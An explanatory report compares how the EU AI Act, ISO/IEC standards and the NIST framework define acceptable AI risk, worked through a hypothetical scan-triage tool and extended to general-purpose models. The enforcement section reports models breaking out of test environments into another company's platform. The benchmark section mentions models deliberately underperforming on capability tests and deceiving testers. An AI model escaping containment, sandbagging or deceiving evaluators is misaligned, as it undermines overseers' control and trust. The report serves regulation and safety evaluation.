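| Measure | Cost per year | Late readings prevented per year | Value | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that moves any scan to the front after an hour | €5,000 | 2 | €100,000 | 0.05 |
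| Retraining on more scans from the minority | €75,000 | 1 | €50,000 | 1.5 |
| A second, independently built model | €500,000 | 1 | €50,000 | 10 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test requires only the clock. ALARP also requires the retraining, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. ALARP probably does not require the second model.

The evidence for an ALARP claim is a list of the measures considered, with the cost and expected effect of each, and the reason for stopping there. The method's weakness is that the result depends on the value placed on an injury. If the hospital chose €5 million instead, the second model would be worth its cost. The method also works badly for fundamental rights, since few people would accept putting a price on discrimination.

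### Comparison with existing practice

A simpler method is to require that the system do no worse than what it replaces. This method needs a baseline measured in the same way as the system's results and broken down by group and site. One year of data gives only an imprecise baseline for the scan tool, because 15 late readings among 100 urgent scans are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 24%.

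The method doesn't require assessors to put a monetary value on an injury, and patients can easily understand it. But if the baseline is poor, almost any tool counts as acceptable. A tool that left 14 late readings a year would pass, even though tool B leaves only 5 at the same hospital. Assessors should therefore also compare the tool with others on the market.

### A fixed numerical target

Engineers who design emergency stops and similar functions often have to keep the rate of dangerous failures below a fixed limit. IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, defines four *safety integrity levels*. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the lowest level allows an average of less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The highest allows less than one in 100 million hours. Engineers choose the level by estimating the risk without the safety function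 and working out how much the function must reduce it.

Tool B misses 5 urgent scans a year, which is almost 60 times the limit for the lowest level. This comparison is harsh, because ranking patients is not normally a functional safety task and the existing queue would do even worse. The levels suit the clock in the table better, because its only function is to act after an hour.

To show by observation, with 95% confidence, that the clock meets the lowest level, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is 34 years at one hospital or one year at 34 hospitals. Engineers therefore also rely on known failure rates of components and on strictly controlled development. Neither method is easy to apply to a trained model, which has no list of parts with known failure rates and often no complete specification.

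TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, addresses this problem. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. Like other technical reports, it contains no requirements.

A successor with requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation, according to the testing company Nemko's guide *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, in May 2024. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

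For now, protecting people with a conventional function is often the most practical option. The clock contains no AI, so an assessor can examine it under IEC 61508 without understanding how the model ranks scans.

### The meaning of "technically feasible"

The choice of method matters under the AI Act because "technically feasible", read literally, does not take cost into account. On that reading, the Act would require all three measures in the table, including the second model, which costs ten times its value.

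The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 required makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace this phrase to the EU's medical device rules, which add that the reduction must not harm the balance of benefit and risk. The draft left out this condition. In 2010 the Commission had objected to a medical device standard that treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the European edition of the standard then excluded economic considerations.

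Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe the results as dubious. An industry group of notified bodies reported uncertainty about where makers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so the rule against considering costs had apparently led companies to hide that they were considering them.

In the final Article 9, "technically feasible" and "appropriate and targeted" come from the European Parliament's proposal, and the limit to risks that makers can "reasonably" mitigate comes from the Council's. But legislators did not adopt the Parliament's wording that the residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable.

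Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which makers of high-risk systems must reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. If even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk, nobody should deploy the system. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the Act more strictly and argues that it does not allow a system's benefits to be weighed against its risks.

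Some weighing of risk reduction against its drawbacks seems unavoidable. A tool that flagged all 10,000 scans would never rank an urgent scan below a harmless one, but it would no longer sort them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention a similar case from ISO guidance, an electrical surgical instrument that would be less dangerous at a power too low to work. Measures under Article 9 must also be "appropriate", which is hard to judge without considering their cost and whether they make the system less useful.

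Teichmann's reading is therefore more workable, but Article 9 does not contain the words "grossly disproportionate", and the Commission has rejected ALARP before. A maker that refuses the second model because of its cost should put the calculation in its risk file, where a notified body can challenge it. The scan tool's maker has another argument, because benefits expressly count under medical device law and Article 9(10) lets makers combine the two risk procedures.

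### Balancing characteristics or meeting every requirement

A system can also be strong in one respect and weak in another. NIST calls for balancing the characteristics of trustworthiness according to the context, yet it also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". These statements are consistent if balancing means deciding where to spend effort, and strength in other characteristics can only partly make up for the weakest one. For example, NIST calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable. It doesn't specify how weak a characteristic may be, and it still plans to develop guidance on trade-offs.

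The AI Act has a firmer rule. Testing must ensure that a high-risk system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 9(4) mentions "an appropriate balance", but only in implementing the measures that fulfil those requirements.

Suppose another company offers a tool that would leave only 2 late readings a year, spread evenly across groups and hospitals. The tool keeps no record of its rankings, to protect patients' privacy. Under the NIST framework, a hospital could decide that fewer delays and better privacy outweigh the loss of accountability, and document its reasons. But the tool would not comply with the AI Act, however few late readings it left, because Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

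Rejecting the tool under the cumulative rule leaves the hospital with 15 late readings. The maker can solve the problem by adding logs that replace patients' names with codes, and the rule gives it more reason to do so than a balancing approach would. The rule works best when a missing feature is easy to add, as it is here. It causes more trouble when two requirements conflict, for instance when a change that makes the tool more robust also makes it less accurate. The Act then allows some judgement, because it requires "appropriate" levels of both.

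### The decision on the scan tool

The hospitals and the maker have three realistic options. They can use tool B unchanged at both hospitals, use it unchanged at the first hospital only, or use it at the first hospital with the one-hour clock. If both late readings that the clock prevents are those of minority patients, the first hospital would have 3 late readings a year with the clock, 2 among the 20 urgent minority patients and 1 among the other 80.

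| Approach | Both hospitals, unchanged | First hospital, unchanged | First hospital, with the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP | No, cheap measures remain | No, the clock is cheap | Only after retraining |
| Existing practice, by group and site | No, the second hospital does worse | Doubtful, minority patients may do worse | Yes |
| At most 10% late in every group and site | No | No, 20% for the minority | Yes, but only just |
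| Guide 51 | Not tolerable at the second hospital if existing practice is the limit | Unclear, as the guide has no rule on groups | Probably tolerable |
| NIST framework | Hard to justify | Possible, but the hospital would have to defend the result for the minority | Possible with documented reasons |
| AI Act | No | No, a feasible design measure is missing | After retraining; on a literal reading, only with the second model too |

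The best choice is to restrict the tool to the first hospital, install the clock and start retraining. A maker subject to the AI Act should finish the retraining before sale. The second hospital would still have 15 late readings a year, so the two hospitals would have 18 in total, compared with 25 if both used the tool unchanged and 30 today.

The restriction should name the supported scanners and not just the hospital, because the first hospital may replace its equipment. The tool itself should enforce the restriction.

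Approval should be provisional. Two late readings among 20 patients meet the 10% target, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The hospital should count late readings by group and agree beforehand what result would make it switch the tool off. Meeting the target would not show whether the tool discriminates.

All these results depend on the assumption that staff leave unflagged scans until last. If the second hospital could show that its radiologists read unflagged scans as promptly as before, the case for excluding it would be much weaker.

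### The objection to leaving "acceptable" to industry

In a 2000 paper on precaution, the European Commission called judging what level of risk is acceptable for society "an eminently political responsibility". Article 9 leaves the first judgement to a company that earns money if it finds the risk acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino raise this objection, although they favour a flexible test. They add that standards bodies consist largely of industry insiders, have little experience with human rights and give civil society little opportunity to take part.

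Relying on good industry practice does not remove the problem, because if leading companies define the state of the art, their commercial decisions can move the threshold for acceptable risk for everybody else. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite a January 2023 news report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, and attribute the change to competition with OpenAI.

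The main reply is that no legislature could set a single acceptable level of risk for hospital scans, recruitment and border control. Someone who knows the system has to judge the risk, and the provider's judgement is not final. Teichmann notes that the Act also provides external reference points, such as the EU Charter and court rulings on fundamental rights. The European standards will probably not set numerical limits. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) describes EN 18228 as a structured process for meeting Article 9, and the draft standard leaves each provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

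This reply is fairly convincing for the scan tool if a notified body reviews the maker's reasoning before sale. It is weaker for most systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software, because their makers are allowed to carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An authority might not examine the threshold until the system had rejected thousands of applicants.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose more guidance from public regulators and a real say for the people affected as remedies. The Parliament's version of Article 9 would have involved "experts and external stakeholders" where relevant, but the final article omits them. A maker can still consult them. Before fixing its threshold, the scan tool's maker could ask patient groups, including some from the minority, whether they would accept 2 late readings among 20 patients in return for fewer delays overall.

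## Assessing general-purpose AI models

An assessor can count how often the scan tool fails at its one task, but a *general-purpose AI model* has no single task. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of AI Act definitions, describes it as a model with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and become part of many other systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples.

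Most of the definitions compared so far depend on a known task or stated conditions, such as the "intended purpose" in the AI Act or the "defined conditions" in TS 5723. If a provider tested a general-purpose model as thoroughly as the scan tool, with 60 cases for each condition, then 50 uses, 20 languages and ten user groups would make 10,000 combinations and require 600,000 tests. These tests would still miss any use that nobody had thought of.

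The provider could narrow the conditions in its terms of use, for instance by forbidding medical questions, but people will ask them anyway. A manual that limits the scan tool to sharp images has the same weakness. Guide 51's definition of safety does not require defined conditions, but applying it requires a context, because the tolerable risks would differ between a classroom and an emergency department.

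The AI Act separates general-purpose AI models from the systems that companies build on them. The high-risk requirements can apply once somebody builds a system with an intended purpose. The models have their own rules, which for most providers concern documentation and copyright. Only providers of models with *systemic risk* have safety duties.

### Systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model and their customers.

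High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition depends on what other companies have built. If much stronger models appear, a model that can help an attacker shut down a power grid may no longer have high-impact capabilities, even though it is just as useful to the attacker. Under Guide 51, its risk would not fall because greater risks had appeared elsewhere.

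The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). This threshold does not adjust automatically as models improve. In a 2025 statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

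### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

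*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to fulfil these duties. Following its Safety and Security chapter is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it gives a provider less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The European Commission considers the chapter relevant only to the small number of providers covered by Article 55.

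Providers that sign the chapter must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
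- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents, discrimination and concentration of power.

### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The provider then compares the model with *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. Tiers are compulsory for the four named risks, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The provider also needs a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do and users can get around its safeguards.

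Suppose a provider places a model in its highest tier for cyber offence if the model breaks into a well-defended network in at least 20 of 100 attempts. Its new model succeeds in 12, but earlier models turned out to be up to 10 percentage points more capable than the provider's tests had shown. With that margin, the true figure could be 22, so the provider cannot assume that the model is below the tier. If its criteria make that tier unacceptable without stronger safeguards, the provider must add them, for example by restricting access to vetted users, and reassess the risk before proceeding.

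The provider chooses the tiers, so the objection to letting companies decide what is acceptable under Article 9 applies here too. It is arguably stronger, because the victims of a pathogen or a blackout may never have used the model. The Code limits the provider's freedom by requiring it to justify its criteria and send the AI Office a report before release. Independent evaluators must normally also test the model. If the provider cannot find qualified evaluators, it may continue without them but must account for the added uncertainty.

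The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. This requirement partly replaces the "defined conditions" of TS 5723. A provider that cannot list every situation in which its model is safe may still be able to say what would invalidate its justification, such as a new tool that lets the model act on its own for days.

### Enforcement since August 2026

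The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

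The first serious test concerns models that attacked outside organisations. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman's warning on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such attacks. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

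It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Read literally, this wording could exclude an unreleased model even if it broke into another company's network. A provider would have a weaker claim to the exclusion if the model were a version of one already on the market.

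The Code is broader because its signatories also agree to manage systemic risks during development. They must report serious cyberattacks, and any case of a model copying itself out of secure storage, within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the Code is voluntary, so it cannot extend the Act's scope for non-signatories. The literal reading of the Act would leave a large gap, since a developer may first discover a loss of control before releasing the model.

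### Cybersecurity without robustness

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure. Nolte and colleagues find that Article 55 requires cybersecurity but does not explicitly require robustness. A provider therefore has no express duty under Article 55 to make its model withstand noisy data or a change in the kind of data it receives. The Act does not explain the omission. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it may result from the political negotiations, because the first draft did not cover general-purpose models.

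The Code partly fills the gap by listing "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk. The listing covers a fault that could disrupt electricity supplies across Europe, but probably not one that makes a single hospital's tool unreliable.

The required level of cybersecurity is also uncertain. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level and Article 15 an "appropriate" one. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" means a minimum or the same level as "appropriate". A minimum would make sense because nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. But the second reading has better support, because the French, Spanish, German and Italian texts each use one word for both terms, and all the language versions have equal legal force.

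To meet this requirement under the Code, signatories must protect against outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They must also protect against insiders, which under the Code include AI models. This part of the Code does not apply to models less capable than one anyone can already download.

### The NIST Generative AI Profile

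NIST published its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) in July 2024 as a companion to version 1.0 of its framework. The profile covers AI that produces text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks and lists the characteristics of trustworthiness relevant to each. For *confabulation*, in which a model confidently presents false information, these include safety as well as validity and reliability. For the risk that a model helps with chemical or biological weapons, they include safety and explainability.

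Many of the risks involve several characteristics. If a chatbot invents a drug dose, for example, the error is a failure of validity that becomes a safety problem when a patient takes the dose. An assessor can use the links between risks and characteristics to decide which properties to examine, but the links include no thresholds. The profile and the Code both cover weapons and cyberattacks, but unlike the Code, the profile has no separate entry for loss of control.

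The July 2024 profile is probably still current, because NIST presents its December 2026 draft as a successor to the framework, not to the profile. If NIST changes the framework's seven characteristics, it will also need to revise the profile's links to them.

### Product safety and societal safety

"Safety" now has two common meanings. In product safety, it mostly means protection from injury or damage caused by a particular product in foreseeable use. In debates about advanced models, it often means protection from severe harm to society, including harm to people who never used the model. The Code uses both senses. It lists "risks to safety" as one of five types of systemic risk, but its "safety mitigations" are measures against all five, including the manipulation of voters, which may not injure anyone.

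A model can be acceptable in one sense while a system built on it fails in the other. Suppose two companies build new scan tools on different general-purpose models, and staff read every missed scan too late:

| | Provider's assessment of systemic risk | Urgent scans read late, out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | Not applicable | 15 | Baseline |
| Tool E | Complete, all risks acceptable | 20 | Compliant model, unsafe tool |
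| Tool F | None, although Article 55 requires one | 5 | Non-compliant model, tool safer than the baseline |

The provider of the model behind tool E tested whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. That assessment may be correct, but none of the tests involved brain scans. The maker of the tool has to show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements. Nolte and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system is subject to the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, so complying with Article 55 does not replace complying with Article 15.

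Tool F accepts only scans and returns only a rank, so nobody can use it to ask for help with a virus. People with direct access to the underlying model can ask it for that help, and the model's provider is in breach even if every hospital is satisfied. The breach can still affect patients, because if the Commission orders a recall of the model, the hospital may lose the tool and return to 15 late readings a year. A buyer therefore has a practical reason to ask about the model as well as the tool.

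### What safety benchmarks measure

Providers often support claims of safety with *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. The researchers classified each benchmark by the risks it covers, how it quantifies risk, and how it connects its scores to harm in the real world. They sorted the risks into four groups:

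| Group | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified risks that testers already look for | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected risks that nobody fully understands yet | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Documented problems that safety testers tend to overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Tool B's failure on unfamiliar scanners would fall into the third group, which includes distribution shift. The small number in the last group is less surprising, because a fixed set of questions is a poor way to find risks nobody has imagined. Yu and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that open-ended methods can find some of these risks. The Code requires open-ended testing.

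The benchmarks also measure risk poorly. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of these give a principled reason for the levels. A model that insults a user could therefore get the same score as one that explains how to make a nerve agent. Yu and colleagues also found that 143 benchmarks test only single exchanges, although people often pursue a request over a long conversation. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

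Their ten recommendations concern the same three weaknesses:

- **Coverage:** state which risks the benchmark omits, add open-ended tests, and include known machine learning failures.
- **Risk:** take account of how common harmful requests are, justify levels of severity, and report uncertainty with a safety margin.
- **Measurement:** define the harm and whose values determine it, record exact versions, use data from real conversations, and revise the benchmark with the people affected.

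For the frequency of requests, Yu and colleagues propose a simple formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

In the example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. About 0.05% of real requests concerned self-harm, and 0.14% involved hate or toxicity. The formula therefore estimates that, of every 100,000 real requests, about 1 is an unrefused request about self-harm and 7 are unrefused requests involving hate or toxicity. These estimates are a better guide to everyday exposure than the refusal rates, but the formula is poorly suited to systemic risks, because requests for help with a biological weapon are extremely rare and a single successful one could matter more than thousands of insults.

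The researchers also built a trial benchmark on mental health advice for US teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because the researchers estimated that far more teenagers used its platform. These figures are estimates of exposure rather than counts of observed injuries, but they show why a score for the model alone can miss the "reach" that Article 3(65) includes in systemic risk.

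### What a benchmark score can prove

If a model refuses all 500 dangerous requests in a benchmark, its true failure rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, provided that real requests resemble those in the test. If users make a million such requests a year, the model could still answer up to about 6,000 of them. Someone who searches for a wording that works may succeed more often than an ordinary user.

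| Framework | What a good score can support | What it cannot prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | An estimate of how often a harmful output occurs | That the resulting risk is tolerable |
| TS 5723 | That testers found no dangerous state in the tested conditions | That none exists |
| NIST framework | Validity for a use that resembles the test | Trustworthiness in other uses |
| AI Act, high-risk system | The declared accuracy, if the test matches the intended purpose | That the system meets all the requirements |
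| AI Act, model with systemic risk | That the model has not reached a risk tier | That its systemic risks are acceptable |

Providers often assess systemic risk by measuring a model's dangerous capabilities. A low score is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a high score. Completing a cyberattack in a test shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because it had poor tools or too little time, or because it deliberately underperformed. The Code therefore requires providers to draw out a model's full abilities and to minimise the risk that it deceives its testers.

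Benchmarks matter most under the Code when a provider wants to show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A provider that shows this does not need independent evaluators for the risk in question. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The provider must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. An assessor should check whether both models had the same tools and time, because a restricted test could make a more capable model look no more dangerous than its predecessor.

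## Writing one assessment for all three frameworks

The maker of tool B may have to satisfy a notified body in Europe, a customer that relies on ISO/IEC standards and an American hospital that uses the NIST framework. Most of the evidence would be the same for all three, including the finding that the tool missed 5 of 100 urgent scans. The frameworks differ in what they call that result and in what follows from it. One file can therefore serve all three readers if the assessor records the facts once and draws a separate conclusion for each framework.

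### The combined table

The file starts with the conditions of use and the harms, followed by the legal class, which shows whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. The limit for acceptable risk should be dated before the test results.

In the table for tool B, "no match" means that the framework has no direct equivalent. For the late readings, we assume that staff leave unflagged scans until last.

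| Entry | Scan tool | AI Act | ISO/IEC term | NIST characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and conditions | Moves suspected urgent scans forward; a radiologist reads every scan; only the first hospital's scanner models | Intended purpose, Article 3(12) | Defined conditions (TS 5723) | Valid and reliable |
| Harm to health | Injury after a late reading | Article 9 | Harm (Guide 51) | Safe |
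| Harm to fundamental rights | Unauthorised access to scans; worse results for a minority | Article 9 | No match; privacy and bias cover parts | Privacy-enhanced; fair |
| Legal class | High-risk, if it is a medical device that needs a notified body | Article 6(1) | No match | No match |
| Results by error type | 95 urgent scans found, 5 missed, 295 false alarms, 9,605 correct dismissals | Accuracy, Article 15 | Accuracy (TS 5723), a loose match | Valid and reliable |
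| Results by site | Missed: 5 of 100 urgent scans at the first hospital, 20 of 100 at the second | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Robustness (TS 5723) | Valid and reliable |
| Results by group | Missed: 4 of 20 for the minority, 1 of 80 for others | Bias, Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Bias (22989); no match for fairness in TS 5723 | Fair |
| Results of attacks | Not yet tested | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) | Security (TR 24028), a loose match | Secure and resilient |
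| Residual risk | With the one-hour clock, about 3 late readings a year: 2 of 20 and 1 of 80; limit of 10% in every group | Article 9(5) | Tolerable risk (Guide 51) | Safe, but with no threshold |
| Decision | Only the first hospital's scanners, with the clock and after retraining | Article 9, then conformity assessment | Safe if the risk is tolerable (Guide 51) | No match; part of the *manage* function |
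| Decision-maker | A named person at the maker for the sale, and one at the hospital for its use | The maker, then the notified body | The standards committee or the manufacturer (Guide 51) | Accountable and transparent |

The four error counts are the easiest evidence to reuse. A notified body can check them against the accuracy the maker declares under Article 15. Someone using the NIST framework can calculate the false positive and false negative rates from them, and a hospital can apply its own weights to them.

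The results by group are harder to reuse. They show that the tool works less well for the minority group. That is what someone using the NIST framework needs to know about fairness, but Article 10 also calls for evidence about the training scans.

An assessor should leave "no match" in the table rather than fill the cell with the nearest term. If the ISO/IEC cell for fundamental rights contained only "privacy", a reader might conclude that an ISO/IEC privacy test had also covered discrimination. For fairness, the assessor can add the 22989 term "bias" or the hospital's own limit on differences between groups, but fairness is still not a TS 5723 term.

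The file should also give the edition of every document it uses, because several of them may soon change.

### Published mapping tables

NIST has published *crosswalks*, which match parts of its framework to parts of other documents. One covers ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications. NIST finds counterparts in 5339 for five of its seven characteristics, including fairness, but none for safety or privacy. 5339 also includes controllability, predictability and dependability, which have no counterpart in the NIST list.

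Guide 51 and TS 5723 each define safety, even though the cell for safety is empty. Fairness has a counterpart in 5339 but no entry in TS 5723. A claim that a characteristic "maps to ISO/IEC" is therefore incomplete without the name of the document.

The crosswalk pairs headings with clause numbers but does not compare the definitions. NIST notes that the two lists do not align exactly. It also notes that its characteristics describe a *socio-technical* system, which includes the people and organisations around the software. The guide treats the characteristics as belonging to the application. A test of tool B's software alone might therefore satisfy the ISO/IEC side of a row but only part of the NIST side.

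Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that such tables mislead when they present matching entries as substitutes. The AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation manages its AI work, differ in legal force, in what they govern (a system, a risk process or an organisation) and in how they determine risk. Dhiman compares them on five levels, from purpose to evidence, and groups their contents into eight subject areas, so that an organisation can keep one set of controls and evidence while recording three separate conclusions about risk. The article works through two examples, a clinical decision-support system and a credit-scoring system.

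Keeping the conclusions separate is the most useful part of this proposal. However, Dhiman overstates one difference by saying that the Act defines risk mainly through fixed lists. The lists help determine a system's legal class, but Article 9 then requires the maker to estimate the risks of its particular system, much as NIST does. Dhiman developed the proposal from documents, with large cloud-based organisations in mind, and acknowledges that no long-term field study has validated it.

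### Risk lists and summary grades

Schnitzer and colleagues used the text of the Act to derive a list of things that can go wrong with an AI system. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements, removed 24 that created no separate duty for companies that make or use high-risk systems, and classified the remaining 87. For each requirement that addressed an AI-specific risk, the raters named the source of that risk. For example, one rater wrote "incomplete data" for the rule in Article 10 on representative and complete data. Article 13's requirement to print the maker's contact details has no such source, because it only concerns documentation.

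An assessor can use the resulting list to look for hazards missing from the harm entries. The list cannot show compliance, because most of the 87 requirements concern processes and documents. The raters were AI engineers and researchers. Lawyers might interpret some requirements differently.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to summarise test results without hiding the worst ones. Its profile covers eight dimensions, including safety, fairness and human oversight, and applies to language models, AI agents and models that combine text with images or sound. Each dimension receives a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). Anyone who also wants an overall score must declare the weights before scoring.

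Some failures override the normal bands. For example, if an agent's rate of unsafe actions reaches 20%, its safety band is 0 regardless of its other safety results. A rate of 19% would not trigger this override, so a hospital would need a much lower limit. Raza and colleagues take their definition of trustworthiness from TS 5723, but they cite no standard for fairness. They do not intend the profile to replace a legal conformity assessment, and they have not yet validated it in real deployments.

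Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) grade each risk by its worst result in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, which was developed at the audit firm Eticas and links 70 kinds of risk to 18 frameworks. They illustrate this with published results on how often an early version of GPT-4 disclosed an email address that a user had entered. It did so in 0% of trials with no example of disclosure to follow, 51% with one example and 84% with three. The average of 45% would hide how few examples it took to make the model disclose the address in most trials. They also note whether each problem is isolated or widespread.

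For tool B, this method would emphasize the 20% of urgent scans missed among minority patients over the 5% missed overall. Because the groups are so small, the assessment should report the number of patients and the number of groups compared beside the worst result.

The email test also shows the limits of reusing evidence. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link the risk it tests to seven frameworks, but in the AI Act they match it only to the part of Article 15(5) on confidentiality attacks. A good result would leave the other attacks in Article 15(5) untested. Eticas publishes its severity thresholds only for worked examples, so outsiders cannot reproduce most of its grades.

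### Progress on the European standards

CEN and CENELEC have completed their first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and monitoring after sale.

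The standards that matter most for test results are less advanced:

| Subject | Document | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; the German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began in August |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project as new as the one on accuracy |
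| Software that interprets images | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft from May |
| Bias | Part of the requested work on data | In preparation |

In the European Commission's standardisation request, bias falls under data, one of the ten areas, rather than being an area of its own. The standards for data must cover everything in Article 10.

The request expires on 28 February 2027. The projects on accuracy and robustness are unlikely to be finished by then, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

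Under the request, each harmonised standard must contain an annex that links the standard's clauses to the Act and identifies relevant requirements the standard does not cover. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails. A standard also may not claim to cover a legal requirement merely by referring to another standard. An assessor should read this annex first, because it shows how far the presumption of conformity extends.

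A planned technical report will explain how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*, the report will contain no requirements or guidance and will not create a presumption of conformity.

The drafting process has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness. Finished standards may be easier to obtain, because the Court of Justice recognised in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. According to the Commission's request, people may apply for access to those written for the AI Act.

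### What to rely on in the meantime

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which would have to show that a product does not comply. Draft standards do not have this effect, so the scan tool's maker has to justify its own methods for accuracy, robustness, bias, cybersecurity and risk management.

Makers may use guides, legal opinions or their own reading of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these may be available earlier than the standards or suit a particular situation better, but they give no presumption of conformity.

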